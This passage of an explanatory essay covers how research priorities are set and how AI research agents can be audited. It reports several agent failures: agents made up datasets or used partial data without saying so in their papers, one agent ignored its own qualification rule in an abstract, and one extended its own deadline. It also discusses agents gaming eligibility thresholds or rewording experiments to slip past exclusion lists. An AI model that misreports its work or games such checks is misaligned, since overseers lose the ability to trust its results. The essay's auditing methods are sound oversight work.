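The instructions given to the experts matter too. Rudan, El Arifeen and colleagues (2011) asked 45 researchers to score 158 research questions for *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*. Questions about getting existing care to more children scored especially well. This may be good advice, but the deadline was only a few years away, which put any new vaccine or drug at a disadvantage. The same experts might have ranked the questions differently with a deadline of 2035.

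A project with almost no chance of success can still rank highly on this score, as it can when the scores on a drug repurposing dashboard are averaged. CHNRI's standard criteria also omit the cost of the research, so a funder would need to consider that separately.

### Kitcher's case for public deliberation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a standard for judging all these methods in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). His ideal is a discussion among people who represent the different views in a society. Experts explain what each line of research might deliver, and the participants learn about one another's needs and revise their preferences before agreeing on priorities. Kitcher prefers this to a simple vote on research topics because most voters know little about what science could achieve.

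Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches the one such a discussion would have produced. The discussion doesn't have to take place, so scientists working freely could meet the standard by luck, and an elected government could fail to meet it.

In *Global Health and the Scientific Research Agenda*, Flory and Kitcher (2004) argued that diseases should receive research money in proportion to the suffering they cause, insofar as they are equally tractable.

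The strongest reply is that nobody can observe what an ideal discussion would decide. A minister, a company and a charity could each claim that informed citizens would support its priorities. Real panels don't settle which claim is right, because their members have limited time and depend on the experts who brief them. If those experts all work on vaccines, the panel may learn very little about clean water.

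This reply makes Kitcher's standard hard to use for choosing between two reasonable agendas, but the standard can still identify a bad one. If a disease kills many poor people, researchers have promising ideas and almost nobody funds them, it is hard to believe that a group including those patients would have agreed to this. Funders can also get closer to the ideal, for example by letting patients question the experts or by publishing the options they rejected.

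### Polanyi's case for leaving the choice to scientists

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case against central direction of science in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle together. A manager who assigned pieces in advance would slow them down, because nobody knows where a piece belongs until others are in place. The group does better if everyone can see what the others have done and looks for the next piece they can fit.

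Each researcher knows a small area of science well and can see when a result in a neighboring area raises a new question. Polanyi argued that no central authority could collect all this knowledge in time to use it. No one can predict which discoveries will be useful, either. In January 1945, Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio about practical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

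The strongest reply is that Polanyi's system coordinates scientists with one another but not with the people who need their results. A researcher can see which piece of the puzzle fits next without knowing that Parkinson's patients worry more about falling. Scientists' choices also depend on grants, careers and available data, and those influences would remain if governments stopped directing research. The atomic bomb is an awkward example, because building it took an enormous program whose goal governments had set.

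Polanyi's argument is therefore most persuasive for basic research, where nobody can list the benefits in advance. Kitcher's is most persuasive for applied research, where patients know things about their needs that scientists don't. A funder could let scientists largely choose the problems in basic research and give patients and the public more say over which treatments to test.

Polanyi's case for letting scientists choose their own problems doesn't automatically extend to research agents. His jigsaw works because many people with different knowledge look at it independently. A thousand agents running the same model with the same instructions may all pick the same piece, as Fujimura's agent did with satellite data. Anyone who wants to let agents choose freely would first need to show that they find different problems, for instance by giving them different models, sources and starting questions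 and measuring how much their choices overlap.

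## Writing and auditing a research-selection objective

Anyone who lets a research agent choose its own problems must decide what the agent should look for, and usually has to settle for a proxy. A proxy can pass every accuracy test and still favor the wrong choices. One of the best-documented examples is an algorithm that chose patients for extra care in American hospitals.

### A hospital algorithm that used cost in place of need

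In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals fill places in a program offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients in the rest of the top 45%.

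The team compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, for reasons that probably included poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

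The algorithm did not use race as an input, so the developers could not have fixed the problem by removing it. Changing what the algorithm predicted made a large difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
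|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could have defended any of these targets, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. The study is better known for estimating that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict.

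Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of enrollees, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Experts who review an agent's ranked list for a fund may make equally small corrections.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%.

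These results describe an algorithm from the 2010s, and the law has since changed. A 2024 federal rule bans discrimination by clinical decision tools and required compliance by May 2025, according to La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*. In June 2026 the US health department (HHS) announced that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but said it would still enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

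The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires healthcare organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The hospital algorithm used age and sex, so this rule would probably have covered it. But its bias came from the target, and a tool with none of those inputs could have the same flaw.

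Giving a model more information can make this kind of flaw worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained on a synthetic version of the hospital data to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, excluding past costs and demographic details. The smaller model identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the program.

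A model may predict a research idea's citations better if it knows which university the idea came from. If famous universities attract citations regardless of how useful their work is, that input will make the model worse at finding useful ideas.

### When scientists follow the recommendations

A prediction about research can change what scientists study, whereas a prediction about a patient's health doesn't directly change how ill the patient is. In March 2026 Khosrowi distinguished five effects that a system for predicting or recommending research could have.

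| Effect | What scientists do because of the system |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | They do research sooner that they would have done anyway |
| Expansion | They take up worthwhile research that they would otherwise have missed |
| Misdirection | They take up research that isn't worth doing |
| Foreclosure | They give up worthwhile research |
| Prevention | They give up research that isn't worth doing |

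One recommendation can have several of these effects. If it persuades a malaria laboratory to test a new drug target, the laboratory may have to postpone another project. Patients gain only if the new target is more promising than the postponed project.

Developers usually test these systems by checking whether they can predict papers that already exist. The system could not have influenced those papers, so a correct prediction shows that it has learned something about how scientists choose topics. Once scientists read the predictions, a correct one might mean that the system found a promising topic, or only that it led people to work on a poor one. Scientists might also avoid a recommended topic because they expect competition, which would make the prediction wrong even if the topic was good.

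Khosrowi suggests three conditions for a recommendation system to be a good influence on research. People must know which values it promotes, the research community must agree with those values, and the system must actually promote them. Khosrowi thinks current systems fail the first condition, because their targets reflect funding, hype and social networks as well as the quality of ideas. The second condition seems too narrow for medicine, since patients and clinicians often want different treatments studied than researchers do.

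### What the objective should contain

A written objective is the simplest way to tell people which values an agent promotes. The table gives an invented example for a fund that will support 100 projects on infectious diseases.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligible problems | Any disease on a list that the fund fixed before the agent started work |
| Criteria and weights | Expected DALYs averted per dollar, including the cost of trials; each DALY counts equally, whoever the patient is |
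| Protected share | 15 projects on severe, untreated diseases that affect few people, ranked only against one another |
| Exploration | 10 projects drawn by lot from eligible ideas in the lower half of the ranking |
| Limit on repetition | No more than 20 projects may rely on the same dataset |
| Safety exclusions | No research on the fund's list of dangerous work, whatever its score |
| Changes | Only the board may change the objective, and it must publish its reasons |

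The fixed list prevents the agent from splitting a common disease into rare ones, as some companies did to qualify for orphan drug subsidies. The protected share guarantees small groups some projects, whereas an equity weight may be too small to change any decision. But the fund should be able to leave some of the 15 places empty, or it might have to support a hopeless project to fill its quota.

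The lottery projects will probably do worse on average than the others, but they let the fund check its scoring. If the fund supports only ideas with high scores, it will never learn how the rest would have turned out. Ten projects from one year can't show much, but after five years the fund would have 50. If those succeeded about as often as the projects with high scores, the score would be doing very little to pick out better projects.

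A limit on repetition has to cover the whole portfolio. Fujimura's procedure allowed no technology or field to supply more than a third of the questions in a run. But each run started afresh, so the limit couldn't stop the agent from returning to satellite data in later runs.

People should also be able to change the objective, because they often discover new goals as research proceeds. Khosrowi gives the example of machine learning, where concerns about bias and fairness emerged from the research itself and then changed what researchers studied. The agent should not be able to edit the objective, and nobody should change it during a run. Before the later evaluation runs, Fujimura registered a digital fingerprint of every instruction file so that anyone could check that the files hadn't changed. A fund could do this for each version of the objective and rerun the agent after every change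 to see which recommendations differ.

### Dangerous research needs an exclusion

Some research could cause so much harm that no expected benefit should make it eligible. An agent might propose making a virus spread more easily so that scientists can design a vaccine in advance. It estimates that the vaccine would avert 50,000 DALYs and that there is a one-in-a-million chance of an accident starting a pandemic, causing 10 billion DALYs. The expected harm is therefore 10,000 DALYs, so the project looks worthwhile by expected value alone.

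If the true chance of an accident is one in 100,000, the expected harm is 100,000 DALYs, twice the benefit. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such a rare event to within a factor of ten. An agent that ranks thousands of ideas will also tend to favor those whose risks it has underestimated. Most of the people who would suffer in a pandemic had no say in the fund's decision.

The main objection is that a strict exclusion could block research that protects people, including work on vaccines. That is a good reason to let a biosafety committee consider such projects separately, with the power to refuse them, but not to let the agent decide that a larger predicted benefit outweighs a danger.

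Fujimura's procedure checks safety only as part of the last step, after the agent has developed its best questions and sent them to another model. This may be good enough for studies of wetlands, but it would come too late for work on a pathogen, because a detailed plan can be dangerous even if the agent never carries it out.

A fund should apply its exclusions before the agent develops an idea, and again whenever the plan changes. It should define them by what the work would make possible, because an agent could get around a list of forbidden words by describing the same experiment differently. The exclusions should cover the biosafety rules that currently apply to the laboratory and its funders. Someone has to keep the exclusions up to date, since the agent may have learned older rules in training. Laboratory rules may also barely cover a hazardous design that exists only on a computer,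 so the fund should treat legal compliance as a minimum.

### Tests on real research agents

An auditor can learn a lot about an agent by changing one thing and running it again. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) did this with two similar systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They invented a task involving sequences of colored shapes so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

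In one test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate its method. The team gave the datasets meaningless names, divided them into five difficulty levels, and kept those levels secret. In half the runs, the instructions included the best previous score on each dataset.

Adding the scores raised the easiest level's share of The AI Scientist v2's choices from 18% to 47%. Only about a third of its 2,000 research plans named any datasets, so these percentages describe only those plans. When Agent Laboratory chose any of the datasets, it picked the first four on the list about 80% of the time, however the list was ordered and whether or not it saw the scores. An auditor should therefore shuffle any list that an agent has to choose from.

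The team also tested how the systems choose which results to develop or report. They gave each system five completed experiments and, in half of the trials, reversed the experiments' scores on the final test data, so that the one with the worst training and validation results appeared to have the best final score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of the altered trials and never chose it when the scores were unaltered. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. The final test data should play no part in this choice, because selecting results by their final scores makes a method look better than it is.

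These systems ran on models that are now old, and current agents may do better. But the tests take few resources, and an auditor could adapt them to the choice of problems. Fujimura's changes of wording appeared to shift the agent's choice of subject, but other things changed too. In a controlled version, the auditor might run the same agent 20 times with one extra sentence, such as "the readers are doctors in rural clinics", and 20 times without it. If the agent chooses a health problem in 14 runs with the sentence and five without it, the wording very likely matters. If it does so in eight and five, the difference could easily be chance.

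### Logs reveal flaws that papers hide

Both of the systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes made up a dataset or used only part of the one provided, and did not mention it in the paper. To find out how much an auditor gains from seeing an agent's records, the team asked a language model to look for four kinds of flaw:

- choosing unsuitable datasets
- letting test data leak into training
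- misusing measures of performance
- reporting only the results that looked best on the test data.

For each of the four flaws, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Accuracy improved for all four flaws, but data leaks and misused measures were rare in real runs, so the team planted some by hand and edited the records to match. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

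Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 out of 1,000 projects had a particular flaw, then at the rates in the study, the model would catch about 78 of them and also flag 270 sound ones. A person should therefore look more closely at a flagged project before rejecting it.

Fujimura's study gives a real example of what records can add. One draft claimed that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. The reviewer, which had the full records, pointed out that scrambled data changed the results as much as the real data did. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its claim in that situation, but had not followed it in the draft's abstract. The final paper said that an improvement attributable to the satellite data "was not established".

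Logs can be wrong too. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura could correct the times because a separate agent also kept records. An auditor should have at least one log that the research agent can't write to.

The most useful record for auditing an agent's choice of problems is probably its list of rejected candidates, with the reasons for rejection. Fujimura's agent rejected most questions for failing one of its six checks, such as whether it could get the technology it needed. If an agent instead rejects most health questions for low impact scores, someone should check the scoring.

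An agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones, but an auditor can check some of them. If the agent says it rejected a question about snakebite because it had no hospital records, the auditor could provide the records and run the agent again. If it still rejects the question and gives a new explanation, the missing records probably weren't the main reason.

### Tests adapted from hospitals and drug policy

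Other audit tests are proposals for research agents, based on methods that have worked elsewhere.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. An auditor could take research ideas with the same score and compare how much health they would probably add. Suppose an agent gives 80 points each to 20 ideas about diseases of rich countries and 20 about diseases of poor countries. Experts who haven't seen the scores estimate that, at the same cost, the first group would avert an average of 5,000 DALYs per project and the second 12,000. The agent is then undervaluing the second group. Comparing each disease's share of projects with its share of the burden would be simpler, but wouldn't account for tractability.

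An auditor can check whether an agent's proposals cluster just inside a threshold. Suppose an objective copies the Orphan Drug Act's limit of 200,000 patients. It would be suspicious if the agent made 8 proposals for diseases with 160,000 to 180,000 patients and 45 for diseases with 180,000 to 200,000. The auditor could then lower the limit to 150,000 and run the agent again. If the cluster moves to just below 150,000, the agent is probably defining diseases to fit the rule.

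**An auditor can rescore the same ideas with another proxy.** For example, they could rank an agent's ideas by predicted citations and then by patients' ratings of how useful the answers would be. If the two top-50 lists share only ten ideas, the choice of proxy largely determines what gets funded, and the fund should explain its choice. A large overlap is reassuring only if the two proxies have different weaknesses. Citations and online attention both favor popular fields, so rankings based on them could overlap heavily and both be poor.

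A developer may be able to detect a bad proxy before building anything. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure of training data that showed a large difference between high-risk Black and White patients when the target was total cost, but no statistically significant difference when the target was the number of chronic conditions.

### Withholding half of the recommendations

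None of these tests shows whether an agent changes what scientists do. Khosrowi argues that finding this out may require experiments. The simplest is to withhold some recommendations at random and see which of those ideas scientists pursue anyway.

Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran a similar experiment with Wikipedia for *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They arranged for new articles on chemistry topics it didn't yet cover. According to MIT CSAIL, Thompson's laboratory, they published a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. Innovation Growth Lab reports that Wikipedia influenced about one in 830 words in related journal articles, and that papers cited on Wikipedia received more citations. The trial showed that an encyclopedia can affect how scientists write and whom they cite, which is a smaller change than a new research topic.

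In a hypothetical trial, a research agent produces 200 recommendations. The organizers show 100 to scientists and withhold the other 100, then count how many from each group are pursued by scientists within two years. Independent judges, who don't know which ideas the scientists saw, use a standard set in advance to decide which of the completed studies were useful.

| | Shown | Withheld | Difference |
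|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 100 | 100 | |
| Pursued | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Judged useful | 28 | 20 | 8 |

Scientists pursued 70% of the ideas they were shown and 40% of those withheld from them, so showing the recommendations raised the rate by 30 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true effect probably lies between 17 and 43 points. This is a net effect, so the recommendations might have attracted scientists to 35 ideas and put them off five others. Without the withheld group, the agent would seem to have predicted 70% of its topics correctly.

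The 30 extra studies don't show that the agent improved research, because scientists may have pursued them out of trust in a confident recommendation or because they expected funders to like it. The last row of the table gives some evidence of quality. Half of the studies that scientists pursued without a recommendation were useful (20 out of 40). If showing an idea didn't affect the quality of studies that would have happened anyway, only eight of the 30 extra studies were useful (27%). At $100,000 per study, each extra useful result cost $375,000, compared with $200,000 for studies pursued without a recommendation.

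Whether eight useful results justify the extra $3 million depends on what the scientists would otherwise have done with the time and money. The agent made research worse if they gave up 30 studies of which 15 would have been useful, but it helped if the studies they gave up would have been useless. This trial can't show which happened, because it tracks only the recommended ideas and not the work those ideas replaced. A larger trial could do so by showing recommendations to a random half of the laboratories and comparing everything both groups then studied.

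The organizers would also need to show or withhold closely related ideas as a group. If they showed a recommendation about one malaria protein and withheld another about a similar protein, a scientist who read the first might think of the second, and the trial would underestimate the agent's influence. They should exempt ideas that are too urgent to delay from the trial, and release the withheld ideas when it ends.
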